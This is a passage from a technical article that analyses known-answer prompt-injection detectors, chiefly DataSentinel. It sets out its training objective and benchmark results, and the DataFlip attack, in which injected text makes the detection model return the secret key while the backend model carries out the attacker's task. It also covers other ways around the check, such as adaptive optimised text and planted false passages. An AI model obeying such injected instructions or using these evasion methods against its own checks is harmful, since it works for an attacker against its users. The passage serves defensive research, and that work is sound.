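The misses matter because most of the injections that got past the check also worked against the backend model. When plain injections got past the check in the summarisation task, GPT-4 scored 0.83 out of 1 on the injected task. For fake completions that got past it in the grammar task, the score was 0.88.

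The same model did not follow an injection during the check but followed it in the application, as Selvi had warned. This is probably because the detection instruction tells the model to ignore the text, whereas a request to summarise or correct the text requires close attention to it. An injection may therefore override the request but not the detection instruction.

Small details of the prompt may matter too. The benchmark's detection instruction ended with a new line and the label "Text:", followed directly by the text. The check caught every escape-character injection, perhaps because the line break made the injection look separate from the text the model was supposed to ignore. Emails already contain many line breaks, so this result may not hold for them.

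Some injections give the detection model little to act on during the check. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) studied malicious tool documents, descriptions that lead an agent to choose the attacker's tool over others. A known-answer check missed all of them, plausibly because the detection model had no tool to choose, so nothing in the document competed with the request to repeat the key.

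Selvi notes that an injection may fail on one attempt and work on the next, so passing the check once does not prove that a text is harmless. A developer could run the check three times with new keys and flag the text if any answer lacked its key. If an injection kept the key out of the answer 70% of the time and the runs were independent, the chance of missing it would fall from 30% to about 3%. A false positive rate of 1% would rise to about 3%, and the check would use three times as much compute.

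A model that resists injections well makes a poor detection model, because it tends to return the key even when the text is contaminated. If the recent models that Ye and colleagues tested resisted injections as well during a known-answer check as they did on web pages, most of them would pass nearly every contaminated text. The detection model has to be at least as easy to mislead as the backend model, and DataSentinel fine-tunes it to meet this requirement.

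### How clean text can displace the key

The application flags a text whenever the detection model's response doesn't contain the key. It therefore flags a clean email if the model summarises it, answers a question in it, refuses to respond or misspells the key.

GPT-4 rarely made such mistakes. In the 2023 benchmark it returned the key for all 100 clean texts in six of the seven tasks. In the hate-speech task it failed for 7%. Liu and colleagues do not say why, but it may have refused to respond to offensive posts or commented on them. Most of the benchmark's clean texts were one or two sentences or a brief message, and a long email contains more text that could keep a model from returning the key.

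Two papers report very different false positive rates for a smaller model, Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. In DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues found rates of 1% to 10%, depending on the task. Choudhary and colleagues found rates from 79% on text messages to 100% on pairs of sentences. Both papers used the same seven tasks, and Choudhary and colleagues took their detection instruction and key from DataSentinel. With 100 texts per task, the gap is far too large to be chance.

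The version of the model is the most likely cause of the gap. Choudhary and colleagues link to Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. Given a request to repeat a key, followed by a paragraph of text, such a model may just continue the paragraph. Mistral also released a version trained to follow instructions, which should return the key much more often. If Liu and colleagues used that version, the difference could explain most of the gap. But they don't name the version in their paper or in the instructions for their public code, *Open-Prompt-Injection* (2023), which mention only a configuration file for Mistral.

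The prompt's wording could also have contributed. Liu and colleagues ran the untuned check with code from their 2023 benchmark, whose detection instruction ended with the extra "Text:" label. The instruction that Choudhary and colleagues print lacks this label, and a base model can be sensitive to such formatting.

A third possibility is a mistake in the calculation. The formula for the detection rate in Choudhary and colleagues' paper counts answers that contain the key, which is the reverse of their own rule. If they calculated the rates that way, the untuned model's actual false positive rate would be 0% to 21%, much closer to the figure in DataSentinel. But the fine-tuned detector, for which they report a rate of at most 1%, would then have flagged at least 99% of clean texts. That is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect accuracy reported for DataSentinel, so the formula is probably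 a misprint.

None of this establishes the cause. Someone would have to run both versions of Mistral with both prompts to settle it.

The disagreement also affects how to interpret the untuned model's detection rate. Choudhary and colleagues found that the model missed about 2% of combined attacks on average, but it also flagged 88% of clean texts. Because it rarely returned the key even for clean texts, it would have caught most attacks even if the injections had had no effect on it.

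### Clean text that contains instructions

A better model would still raise some false alarms, because some clean text contains instructions that a model could reasonably follow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in DataSentinel. Daniel's email to a colleague could cause such a false alarm. If the detection model writes the short description he asked for and does not repeat the key, the application flags the email. The same could happen with a forwarded list of exam questions or a page of installation steps.

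Articles about prompt injection can also cause false alarms if the detection model obeys an example quoted in them. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out in September 2022 that an application with an injection filter could not translate his blog post on the subject.

We can't infer much about such text from the false positive rates above, because they were measured on standard collections of sentences, reviews and short messages. A developer who wants to use the check on email would have to measure the rate on real messages, including ones that contain requests. The risk of a false positive should also grow as the detection model becomes easier to mislead, because a model that is more likely to follow the attacker's sentence may also be more likely to follow Daniel's.

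## How does DataSentinel change the known-answer check, and how well did it test?

A known-answer check works only if injected text can distract the detection model from the secret key. DataSentinel keeps the check but uses a detection model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to be more easily distracted by injections. If the newsletter tells this model to add a link, the model is more likely to comply and leave out the key, and the application then flags the newsletter. This model would make a very bad assistant, but here it has no tools, and the application discards its answer after checking for the key.

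Training the model only to obey instructions in an email would ruin the check, because a model that never returned the key would flag every email. Training therefore has to teach the model to omit the key when the newsletter contains the sentence about the link and to return it otherwise.

### The defender's objective

The objective uses the same penalty as a classifier's training, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular output. It is called the cross-entropy loss and written $\ell$. As before, $g$ is the detection model, $s_d(k)$ the detection instruction with key $k$, $x_t$ a clean text and $x_c$ a contaminated one. In simplified form, the defender solves

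$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k,\, g(s_d(k) \,\|\, x_t))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k,\, g(s_d(k) \,\|\, x_c))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the training texts. The term for clean text is small when the model returns the key, which keeps the false positive rate (FPR) down. The term for contaminated text has a minus sign, so the objective improves as the key becomes less likely, which keeps the false negative rate (FNR) down.

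The table uses invented probabilities to show how this objective ranks four detection models. Lower is better.

| Detection model | Returns key, clean text | Returns key, contaminated text | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never returns the key | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Resists injections | 99% | 95% | −0.04 |
| Untuned | 95% | 40% | −0.87 |
| Goal of the training | 99% | 1% | −4.6 |

The model that never returns the key catches nearly every attack but gets the worst result, because it also flags nearly every clean text. The resistant model does almost as badly because it misses nearly every attack. The objective falls only when a model returns the key more often for clean text than for contaminated text.

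### The simulated attacker

The defender's objective needs contaminated texts, and a fixed list of known attacks would teach the model only about those attacks. Liu and colleagues instead simulate an attacker who knows the detection model and looks for text that gets past it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, a later paper by an overlapping team, write this attacker's problem as

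$$\max_{x_c} \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{k'}\big[\ell(k',\, g(s_d(k') \,\|\, x_c))\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\ell(y_e,\, f(s_t \,\|\, x_c))$$

where $f$ is the backend model, $s_t$ the user's instruction and $y_e$ the output that would complete the injected task.

The part with $g$ is high when the detection model returns the key, which means the text passes the check. The attacker averages over possible keys $k'$ because it doesn't know which key the application will draw.

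The term with $f$ is high when the backend model does what the attacker wants. Without it, the attacker would do best by sending the newsletter with no injection, which would pass the check perfectly but not steer the backend model. The number $\alpha$ sets the importance of steering the backend model relative to passing the check. Jia and colleagues set it to 1 when they used this attack in their own tests.

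The defender adjusts $g$ to raise the loss on the key for contaminated text, and the attacker adjusts the text to lower that loss. This makes the problem a minimax one, in which the defender looks for the model that does best against attacks tailored to that model. The defender cannot influence the part with $f$, because fine-tuning the detection model leaves the backend model unchanged.

For most injected tasks, the attacker's two aims conflict. The sentence about the link has to be forceful enough to make the backend model add the link, but the detection model has learned to follow forceful sentences. DataSentinel was designed in the hope that any text strong enough to hijack the backend model will also hijack the detection model.

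### Alternating training

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a model with billions of parameters, so Liu and colleagues approximate a solution by alternating between the two sides. They first hold the detection model fixed while an automated, gradient-guided search contaminates the training texts in ways that serve the attacker. Then they hold the texts fixed and fine-tune the detection model to omit the key for contaminated texts and return it for clean ones. The next round repeats the search against the updated model.

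The researchers ran three rounds of training with 500 summarisation examples and Mistral-7B as the detection model. The whole process took about three GPU-hours, so a developer could repeat it for another detection model. The search and the backend model are used only during training, so screening an email still takes one call to the detection model.

The detector was trained only on summarisation examples, so the other six target tasks in the later evaluation were new to it. Jia and colleagues say the training texts also differ in distribution from the benchmark texts. The detector is therefore unlikely to have done well just by recognising familiar data, a problem with many trained classifiers.

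Alternating between searching for attacks and training on them does not guarantee that the final model withstands every attack of this kind. The search finds good attacks but may miss the best ones, and the model does not train on wordings the search never reaches. The process also runs for only three rounds. Liu and colleagues call the method game-theoretic, but the evidence for its robustness comes from tests, not a proof.

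### What the search adds to plain fine-tuning

Each round of DataSentinel's minimax search produces attacks that the current model gets wrong, meaning that it still returns the key. A simpler design would fine-tune the model once to lose the key on a list of handwritten attacks. The model could then learn to drop the key whenever it encounters certain phrases, much as some classifiers learned to react to the word "ignore". More training on the same list would do little to change its response to wordings on which it still returns the key.

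Work on the opposite goal, making backend models resist injections, shows why a fixed list may be too narrow. StruQ fine-tunes models on handwritten injections, but the optimised attack GCG still worked against one of these models more than half the time. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes existing fine-tuned defences as brittle against attacks that were not in their training data.

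But SecAlign is also evidence that broad protection can come from a better training signal, not only from a search for harder attacks. It trains on just two simple kinds of handwritten attack, plain injections and fake completions, but shows the model both the answer it should give and the answer it should avoid. After this training, optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. DataSentinel's results alone therefore don't establish how much of its success is due to its search for hard examples.

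Fine-tuning as a whole clearly improves the check. Jia and colleagues built a tool that finds the injected passage in a contaminated text by running a detector on different parts of it. They scored the overlap between the passage it found and the real one from 0 to 1. For combined attacks, the overlap was 0.66 with an untuned known-answer check and 0.92 with DataSentinel.

### Why resistant models make poor detection models

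Liu and colleagues tried using injection-resistant models, which a developer might already be running, as the detection model. The check missed 99% of contaminated texts with a StruQ model and 95% with a SecAlign model.

The training objectives explain why. Chen and colleagues built StruQ around a front end that puts the developer's instruction and the data in separate fields, and they fine-tuned models to follow only the instruction. On a contaminated input $x$, the training minimises

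$$-\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the correct answer to the legitimate instruction. In a known-answer check the legitimate instruction is the one about the key, so $y_w$ is the key. StruQ's training therefore lowers the same loss on contaminated text that DataSentinel's training raises. On clean text the two agree, because both reward the correct answer.

SecAlign takes StruQ's approach further. Each training example pairs the answer to the legitimate instruction with the answer to the injected one, and training raises the probability of the legitimate answer relative to the other. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the resulting models followed none of the handwritten injections. Their high miss rates in a known-answer check therefore result from the resistance they were trained to have, so one model can't both resist injections and detect them with this check.

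### Results on nine attacks

Liu and colleagues took their seven tasks from the 2023 benchmark. Each served as both the target task and the injected task, so an attacker might turn a request for a summary into a spam judgement. They tested nine attacks on 35,700 contaminated texts. The attacks included the handwritten kinds described at the start and optimised ones such as PLeak, which searches for text that makes the backend model reveal its instructions.

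DataSentinel's FPR was close to zero, and it missed very few attacks. Liu and colleagues report a highest FNR of 7% in their text, but the largest value for these attacks in their tables is 2%. Both figures are far below the worst miss rates of the untuned GPT-4 check in the 2023 benchmark.

The DataSentinel paper also tested the 2024 version of Meta's Prompt Guard. Under one attack, Prompt Guard missed nothing, but it flagged between 60% and 100% of clean texts. Where it flagged every clean text, catching every attack doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The untuned known-answer check with Mistral-7B flagged at most 10% of clean texts, and fine-tuning removed most of those false alarms. Fine-tuning makes the model easier to distract, but the defender's objective also includes a term for clean text, which trains the model to return the key when there is no other instruction to follow.

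A single check took 0.7 seconds with a 1-billion-parameter detection model, compared with 1.6 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter model. Checking the morning's twelve emails one after another would take about eight seconds with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one, though the application could run the checks in parallel.

The FPR calls for the most caution because the benchmark has only 700 clean texts. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true FPR could be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. In the earlier example of 100,000 documents with ten attacks, that rate would produce about 400 false alarms for ten true ones.

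The benchmark's texts are also short, and *PIArena* reports that DataSentinel raised many false alarms on long documents, though few on short ones.

A low FPR on the benchmark is also weak evidence of how a detector handles harmless requests like Daniel's. *AlignSentinel* (2026), a later detector, addresses that problem by separating inputs whose instructions conflict with the application's task from those whose instructions fit it and those with no instructions.

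Good results on one attack also don't always carry over to others with the same goal. DataSentinel missed none of the PLeak texts. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested the released model on a different collection of queries meant to extract hidden instructions, and the model flagged only 38.3% of them. The paper's explanation is that these queries often just ask for the hidden instructions, without telling the model to drop a task. The check's design may also contribute. The detection model's instruction contains the key, so if the model answered such a query by repeating that instruction, the answer would contain the key and the query would pass.

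### Pieces of a text

A developer might want to run DataSentinel on parts of a document to keep the texts short or to locate the injection. Jia and colleagues found that it rarely misjudged whole texts contaminated with the combined attack, but it missed 81% of the contaminated segments when they ran it on each segment of those texts separately. A version they had also trained on segments still missed 63%.

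One problem is that a cut can fall in the middle of an instruction and leave too little in either half for the detection model to follow. Another is that a segment may contain only injected data, such as the link in the newsletter. The link alone contains no instruction to follow, so the model returns the key. DataSentinel can find injected data only when an instruction accompanies it.

In a related experiment, Jia and colleagues spread an injection over three consecutive reviews for each of 30 products, alongside seven clean reviews per product. The table shows how well a detector identified the contaminated reviews. NeuralExec is an optimised attack.

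| Method | Clean flagged, combined | Contaminated missed, combined | Clean flagged, NeuralExec | Contaminated missed, NeuralExec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel, each review separately | 60% | 69% | 19% | 82% |
| Version trained on segments, each review separately | 44% | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| Version trained on segments, groups of reviews | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

A 60% FPR on clean reviews is far higher than the near-zero FPR on the benchmark. The attack can't be why this share differs between the combined attack and NeuralExec, since the detector examined each clean review alone. The tests may have used different reviews. Either way, the benchmark FPR does not hold for every sort of short text, even in tests by some of DataSentinel's own developers.

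The method in the last row gives the detector more context by checking the reviews in growing groups. It looks for the first review that makes the detector flag the group when added, sets that review aside, and repeats the search. A further step, based on how well passages fit together, handles reviews that contain mostly injected data.

The assistant could apply the same idea to the twelve emails by checking them all in one call. If the key were missing, it could keep halving the set until it found the email responsible. Finding a single contaminated email this way takes about four more calls, compared with twelve to check each email separately. The saving depends on the detector being accurate on twelve emails at once, and the false alarms on long documents in *PIArena* make that doubtful.

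### The adaptive tests

Liu and colleagues also attacked the finished detector with text optimised against it. As in training, the attacker knew everything about the set-up except the key. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these texts in all but one of the reported pairings of target and injected task.

*PromptLocate* gives some further evidence that evading the detection model makes an attack less effective against the backend model. On average over the 49 pairings of tasks, the combined attack scored 0.50 out of 1 for how well the backend model carried out the injected task. The score fell to 0.24 when Jia and colleagues optimised the separator to get past a version of DataSentinel as well, and to 0.14 when they also optimised the wording of the injected instruction.

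The numbers could also be the result of a weak search. Optimising one text for two models and an unknown key is hard, and a search can get stuck even when better texts exist. Google's researchers suspected something similar when attacks adapted to their perplexity filter did worse than the originals. The attackers in these tests also use much the same search that produced DataSentinel's training examples. We should expect a detector to do well against the kind of attack it trained on, even if the individual texts are new, so an attacker with a different method would be a harder test.

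### When the injected task is the target task

The exception was sentiment analysis. When the user asked whether a text was positive or negative and the attacker wanted to control the answer, DataSentinel missed 87% of the adaptive attacks.

This happens because the user has already given the instruction that the attacker needs. Normally the injected text has to tell the backend model to do something different, and that foreign instruction triggers the detection model. Here the attacker only has to add words that tip the judgement from negative to positive, which can be done without giving any instruction. The detection model processes the result like any other product review and returns the key, so the attacker can mislead the backend model without making detection more likely.

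The remaining problem is ordinary adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model makes a mistake in the task it is already doing. Image and text classifiers have had this problem since long before prompt injection. A better detector of instructions would not solve it, because the input may contain no instruction. Further minimax training probably wouldn't solve it either. To flag such texts, the detection model would have to fail to repeat the key when given reviews that differ from clean ones only in word choice, and false alarms would rise.

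*PIArena* found the same weakness in question answering. An application answered questions from a set of passages, and the attacker planted a passage with false information that supported a wrong answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and the score for answers without an attack.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0.91 |
| DataSentinel | 44% | 0.80 |
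| Prompt Guard | 74% | 0.83 |
| PIGuard | 81% | 0.91 |

DataSentinel did best of these three detectors, so some of the false passages evidently distracted the detection model. It also flagged some clean passages, so the application lost some good answers. The attack still worked 44% of the time, which is a serious threat, and *PIArena* concludes that all the defences it tested are ineffective here. It recommends checking the content itself and limiting what the application can do.

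A passage that merely contains a falsehood is not a prompt injection, so a detector that passes it has made no error. But an attacker can choose to use a falsehood instead of an injected instruction. The supplier's newsletter could omit the sentence addressed to the model and present the link as its most important news. A faithful summary would then include the link, and DataSentinel would have no injected instruction to detect.

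The remaining attacks do need a foreign instruction, such as one telling the assistant to forward a message when the user asked for a summary. Choudhary and colleagues argue that even for these attacks, a detection model that follows instructions more closely makes the check easier to evade, because the attacker's text then has more control over the model's answer.

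## Why can an injected instruction pass a known-answer check?

A known-answer check passes a text if the detection model returns the secret key. This assumes that a model that returns the key has ignored any instructions in the text. Choudhary and colleagues showed in 2025 that this assumption can be false. An injected instruction can itself lead the model to return the key, so a contaminated text can pass.

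### The attacker doesn't need to know the key

The key is random, so the attacker cannot guess it. DataSentinel compares this to the standard assumption in cryptography that attackers do not have the secret key. But the detection model can only repeat the key if it is in the prompt, and the application puts the newsletter in the same prompt. The check also depends on the model following instructions in the newsletter. The application only checks whether the answer contains the key, not why the model included it.

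An attacker can get past the check without learning the key, because the model that processes the attacker's text already has the key, and the check relies on that model following instructions. If the model follows the newsletter's instructions and its answer contains RKVTQMB, the newsletter passes. The comparison with cryptography fails here, because a program that uses a secret key to verify a message does not take instructions from the message.

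The same text must also make the backend model do the injected task. One text can do both because the two models receive it after different instructions, with the detection model asked for a key and the backend model for a summary. Choudhary and colleagues wrote such a text by hand and called the attack DataFlip. Their attacker knows the form of the detection instruction and can query both models, but has no access to their weights and runs no automated search. Liu and colleagues had assumed a much stronger attacker, with full access to both models.

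Willison had objected more generally in September 2022 that injected text can contain instructions for the detector as well as the application. He considered the idea of guarding language models with more language models fundamentally flawed.

Replacing the key with a question would not remove the problem. DataSentinel's rule works with any instruction whose answer only the defender knows, so the application could request the sum of two random numbers instead. The answer would not appear in the prompt, but the detection model would still have to be able to calculate it, and could therefore also do so in response to an instruction in the newsletter.

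### Two ways to miss an injection

Choudhary and colleagues separate two kinds of failure. The detection model may ignore the injection and repeat the key as the application asked, with probability $e_1$. Alternatively, it may follow the injected instruction, with probability $e_2$, and return the key as a result. The miss rate for a contaminated text $x_c$ is therefore

$$\Pr\big[k \in g(s_d(k) \,\|\, x_c)\big] = e_1 + r\,e_2$$

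where $r$ is 1 if following the injected instruction produces the key and 0 if it does not. An ordinary injection has nothing to do with the key, so $r$ is 0 and the miss rate is $e_1$. An informed attacker, who knows how the check works, can write the text so that $r$ is 1. The miss rate is then $e_1 + e_2$.

The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect on three detection models.

| Detection model | Ignores injection ($e_1$) | Follows injection ($e_2$) | Missed, ordinary attacker | Missed, informed attacker |
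|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists injections | 95% | 4% | 95% | 99% |
| Untuned | 40% | 55% | 40% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned to follow injections | 1% | 97% | 1% | 98% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminates misses of ordinary injections by moving probability from $e_1$ to $e_2$, but this does not help against an informed attacker. The check catches that attacker only when the model follows neither instruction, for example because it continues the newsletter or produces nonsense. A model that reliably follows one instruction or the other therefore gives almost no protection against such an attacker.

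The formula treats $e_1$ and $e_2$ as fixed properties of a model, but in practice both depend on the wording of the text, and a model may follow an instruction only partly. The formula shows how training a model to follow injections can backfire, but finding out how often this happens requires testing.

The misses that Liu and colleagues found in their 2023 benchmark were mostly of the first kind. Such misses do less harm if the backend model also resists the injection. When they used a single StruQ model both to check texts and to do the application's work, it carried out the injected task for only 5% of the contaminated texts it had missed. The missed texts still lowered the model's score on the user's own task from 0.65 to 0.45. Misses of the second kind are more dangerous, because the attacker has written the text to steer the backend model once it passes the check.

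Choudhary and colleagues conclude that known-answer checks are inherently more likely to miss attacks than ordinary classifiers, which have only one kind of error. The comparison is not quite fair, because they count the errors of a known-answer check under an attack designed for it, and an attacker can adapt to a classifier too. Their stronger point is that the check is easy to evade, since a person can do it by hand without a search.

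### What happened in the test

Choudhary and colleagues used the DataSentinel model that Liu and colleagues had released, with the latter's detection instruction and key. They first tested whether the model would return the key because of the attacker's text. For this test, they created 500 detection instructions, each with a different random seven-letter key. The attacker's text also asked for a marker word that the detection instruction did not mention, so an answer containing both the key and the marker was strong evidence that the model was following the attacker's text. The model returned both 94.8% of the time, and changing the marker word made no significant difference.

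This result also shows that drawing a new key for every text would not fix the check. It stops an attacker from reusing a leaked key, but the model returned keys it had never been given before almost every time.

The main test used the same seven tasks as DataSentinel's evaluation. Each injected task was paired with the other six as the user's request, for a total of 600 contaminated texts per injected task. The test excluded cases where the user and the attacker want the same task done, which Liu and colleagues had already acknowledged as a weakness. The table shows the share of attacks that each detection model missed.

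| Injected task | Combined attack, untuned | Combined attack, DataSentinel | DataFlip, untuned | DataFlip, DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 1.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 98.7% |
| Correcting grammar | 0.8% | 0% | 4.5% | 97.5% |
| Detecting spam | 1.2% | 0% | 4.8% | 95.0% |
| Judging sentiment | 1.2% | 0% | 10.5% | 93.7% |
| Spotting duplicate sentences | 1.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 88.2% |
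| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 8.5% | 0% | 8.5% | 87.3% |
| Summarising | 1.5% | 0% | 7.0% | 46.5% |

DataSentinel caught every combined attack, as it had in its designers' own tests. But it missed at least 87% of the DataFlip texts for every injected task except summarising.

The 600 texts for each injected task probably included only about 100 different ones. Choudhary and colleagues left out all clean data, so the attacker's text made up the whole input and did not depend on the user's task. Miss rates this high leave little doubt about the result for this wording, but they are weaker evidence of how other wordings would do.

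The untuned model caught DataFlip mostly because it followed neither instruction. In this experiment it seldom returned the key even for clean texts, so its low miss rates do not make it a better detector. The miss rate for injected spam detection rose from 4.8% to 95.0% partly because fine-tuning made the model able to return the key reliably, which any usable detector must do. Fine-tuning may also have made the model more likely to follow injected instructions, which is how Choudhary and colleagues explain the rise. Separating the two effects would require running DataFlip on an untuned model that returns the key for most clean texts.

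Summarising was the injected task in DataSentinel's training, which may explain why it was the exception. The model had learned to drop the key when a text asked for a summary, and DataFlip had to overcome that training. The 53.5% detection rate is better than Choudhary and colleagues suggest when they call it hardly better than chance. A detector that flagged texts at random would have to flag 53.5% of clean texts to catch as many attacks, and DataSentinel flagged at most 1%. Still, an attacker who could send two different texts might well get one through.

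Choudhary and colleagues tested attacks on four backend models from 2025. They counted an attack as successful only if the text passed DataSentinel's check and the backend model did the injected task correctly. The table shows average scores for three injected tasks. For summarising, the score measures how closely the output matched a reference summary.

| Backend model | Spam: no detector | Spam: DataSentinel | Sentiment: no detector | Sentiment: DataSentinel | Summary: no detector | Summary: DataSentinel |
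|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 59.3% | 64.2% | 59.8% | 22.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.0% | 84.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.2% | 50.3% | 57.3% | 52.7% | 22.2% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 74.8% | 70.7% | 75.7% | 71.3% | 24.5% | 10.4% |

DataSentinel lowered the attacker's score by only about three to five percentage points for spam and sentiment, but by roughly half or more for summarising. Newer backend models might follow injected text less often, which would lower all the scores without making DataSentinel better at detecting it.

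The paper's main figures differ between versions. One abstract gives a lowest detection rate of 0% and a success rate of 91%, while the detailed results used here give a lowest detection rate of 1.3% and a highest success rate of 88.8%.

### Why DataSentinel passed a similar test

Liu and colleagues had anticipated the idea. They wrote two texts by hand, meant to make the detection model return the key while the backend model did the injected task, which was always to judge sentiment. The table shows the range of miss rates across the seven target tasks. It includes results for a version of DataSentinel that they fine-tuned on plain injections, without the search for harder attacks.

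| Detection model | Missed, first text | Missed, second text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0–4% | 0–35% |
| Fine-tuned without the search | 0–39% | 0–98% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 0% |

The untuned model here is a fairer baseline than the one in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment because it flagged at most 10% of clean texts. Fine-tuning without the search raised the miss rate for the first text in six of the seven target tasks. Results for the second text were mixed, but its miss rate rose from 15% to 98% in the grammar task. These figures support the claim that training a model to follow injections can make this kind of attack easier.

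The full version of DataSentinel caught every one of these texts. Its search for harder attacks evidently helped the model detect both handwritten texts, but not DataFlip. The choice of injected task can't explain the difference, because DataSentinel also missed 93.7% of the DataFlip texts in which the injected task was to judge sentiment.

The position of the attacker's text might be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues put theirs after a passage of clean text, as in all the contaminated training examples. DataFlip put it directly after the detection instruction, an arrangement unfamiliar to the model. Position cannot be the whole explanation, though, because DataSentinel caught most of the optimised attacks in which Liu and colleagues let the search change the entire text.

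The wording also differed, and small changes in wording can strongly affect a model of this size. Neither team varied wording and position separately. Testing DataFlip after clean text, and the two earlier texts without clean text before them, would show whether wording or position matters more.

In the meantime, a developer should assume that the attacker can choose where the injected instruction appears. Someone who sends an email usually controls all of it, so an application that checks emails one at a time lets the attacker use the arrangement in DataFlip. If the application checks all twelve messages together, ordinary mail may come first, as in DataSentinel's test. An attacker who can only add a comment to a web page or a product review has less control over what comes before it.

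DataSentinel's success shows that it can detect two particular texts, but an attacker needs only one text that evades it. DataFlip shows that at least one text does so nearly every time, so its test is stronger evidence about DataSentinel's security.

### Training on the new attack

The most obvious fix is to add texts like DataFlip to DataSentinel's training data. Choudhary and colleagues accept that this would help against the texts used in training, but they doubt that it would protect against others, because the same instruction can be worded in countless ways and training can include only some of them. They also see a conflict in training the model to follow injected instructions in general but refuse those that would make it return the key.

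They did not retrain the model, so this is a prediction. The result for summarising gives some reason to think that training could reduce the miss rate, and on the two earlier texts the full DataSentinel did far better than the version without the search. DataSentinel's objective also penalises the model for returning the key on any contaminated text, so in principle it already covers this attack, and the gap may lie in the training examples. During training, the search changed only the separator between the clean text and the injected task. It began with random tokens and ended with a short unreadable string, so it was unlikely to find a fluent instruction that worked like DataFlip.

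But successful retraining would turn the detector into a trained classifier. The model would have to recognise that a text is contaminated even when obeying the injected instruction would produce the key, so returning the key would just be a label for "clean". The check would then lose its main attraction, which was that the model did not have to recognise an attack.

A plain classifier may not be a good replacement. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier on 1,000 examples, half of them contaminated, and it flagged between 10% and 98% of clean texts, depending on the task. When trained against adaptive attacks, it flagged 30% to 72%. With this little training data, at least, the known-answer format produced far fewer false alarms.

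### Hiding the instruction or tightening the rule

DataFlip relies on knowing the form of the detection instruction, but Choudhary and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need the exact wording, so keeping the instruction secret or varying it may not prevent the attack. However it is worded, the detection instruction has a fixed answer, whereas a request for a summary can only be answered from the email. An injected text could exploit this difference to affect the two models differently. Choudhary and colleagues expect such attacks to get easier as models become better at following instructions.

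They did not test an attack on a hidden instruction either. Secrecy would probably make the attack harder, because the attacker would need a text that works for a range of possible instructions. How much harder depends on how the detector is deployed. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) point out that detectors are often fixed and open to repeated queries. An attacker can then keep trying texts until one passes, even without knowing the instruction. DataSentinel's instruction is public, and Liu and colleagues trained the model on that wording. A developer who changed it would at least have to measure the error rates again.

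The application currently accepts any answer that contains the key. A stricter rule that accepted only the key would catch a model that returned the key and then added the newsletter's link. But an informed attacker can aim for an answer that contains only the key, and no rule based on the answer alone could tell that apart from a clean result. The stricter rule would also flag a clean email whenever the model added a polite phrase.

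### Checking pieces of the text

A developer could also run the check on each piece of the email separately and flag the email if any piece fails. This could catch the attack if the attacker's text contains an ordinary injection, such as the sentence about the link. The model might follow that sentence and omit the key if the sentence were checked on its own.

Choudhary and colleagues object that an attacker could write a text in which no piece works as an injection by itself. They also think the method takes too much computation. A text with $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ continuous pieces, so a 500-token newsletter has 125,250. At DataSentinel's speed of 1.6 seconds per check, checking them one after another would take more than two days.

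Cutting only between sentences would require far fewer checks. A newsletter with 25 sentences has 325 runs of one or more consecutive sentences, and checking them all would take about nine minutes. That is still slow for an email assistant, and every additional check can raise a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per piece, the application would flag about 28% of clean newsletters of this length if the errors were independent. DataSentinel's error rate on short pieces was far higher than 0.1% in the tests by Jia and colleagues described earlier.

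### Replacing the obedient model

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a robust detector must not depend on a model that follows injected instructions. Datta and colleagues agree and propose an alternative called SONAR. It uses a language-inference model, which takes two sentences and scores whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The model outputs only these scores, so an injected sentence cannot make it write a key or carry out a task.

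SONAR compares each sentence of the email with the user's request and with the sentences around it. It removes sentences that fit the request badly, along with closely related neighbours, and passes on the rest. In the example, SONAR could remove the sentence about the link and let the assistant summarise the rest of the newsletter, whereas a known-answer check can only flag the whole message. Datta and colleagues report that SONAR reduced the success of attacks to nearly zero and did better than nine other defences.

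A model that can't follow instructions can still make mistakes, and an attacker can search for wording that it scores favourably, as with a trained classifier. Datta and colleagues tested SONAR against attacks of this kind, which used GCG to target its scores. SONAR also needs the user's request, which DataSentinel does not, and a broad request such as "summarise my unread mail" gives it little basis for deciding which sentences belong.

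The same paper also gives an example in which an adaptive attack got past DataSentinel 100% of the time. DataSentinel had caught nearly all of Liu and colleagues' own optimised attacks in most tasks, so its success evidently depends heavily on the attacker's method.

Researchers still use the original detector as a baseline. *MetaPI*, a November 2026 benchmark for agents, runs the released DataSentinel model with a fixed known-answer question on the output of the agent's tools. A good score on ordinary injections in such a benchmark is little evidence of how well the detector would handle an attacker who knows about the check.

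Choudhary and colleagues think a better detector would examine how the model arrives at its answer, for example by checking which parts of the input it attends to. Such a detector might distinguish two identical answers containing the key, if the model's internal activity depends on whether it followed the application's instruction or the newsletter's.

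## Can a detector read the model's internal activity instead of its answer?

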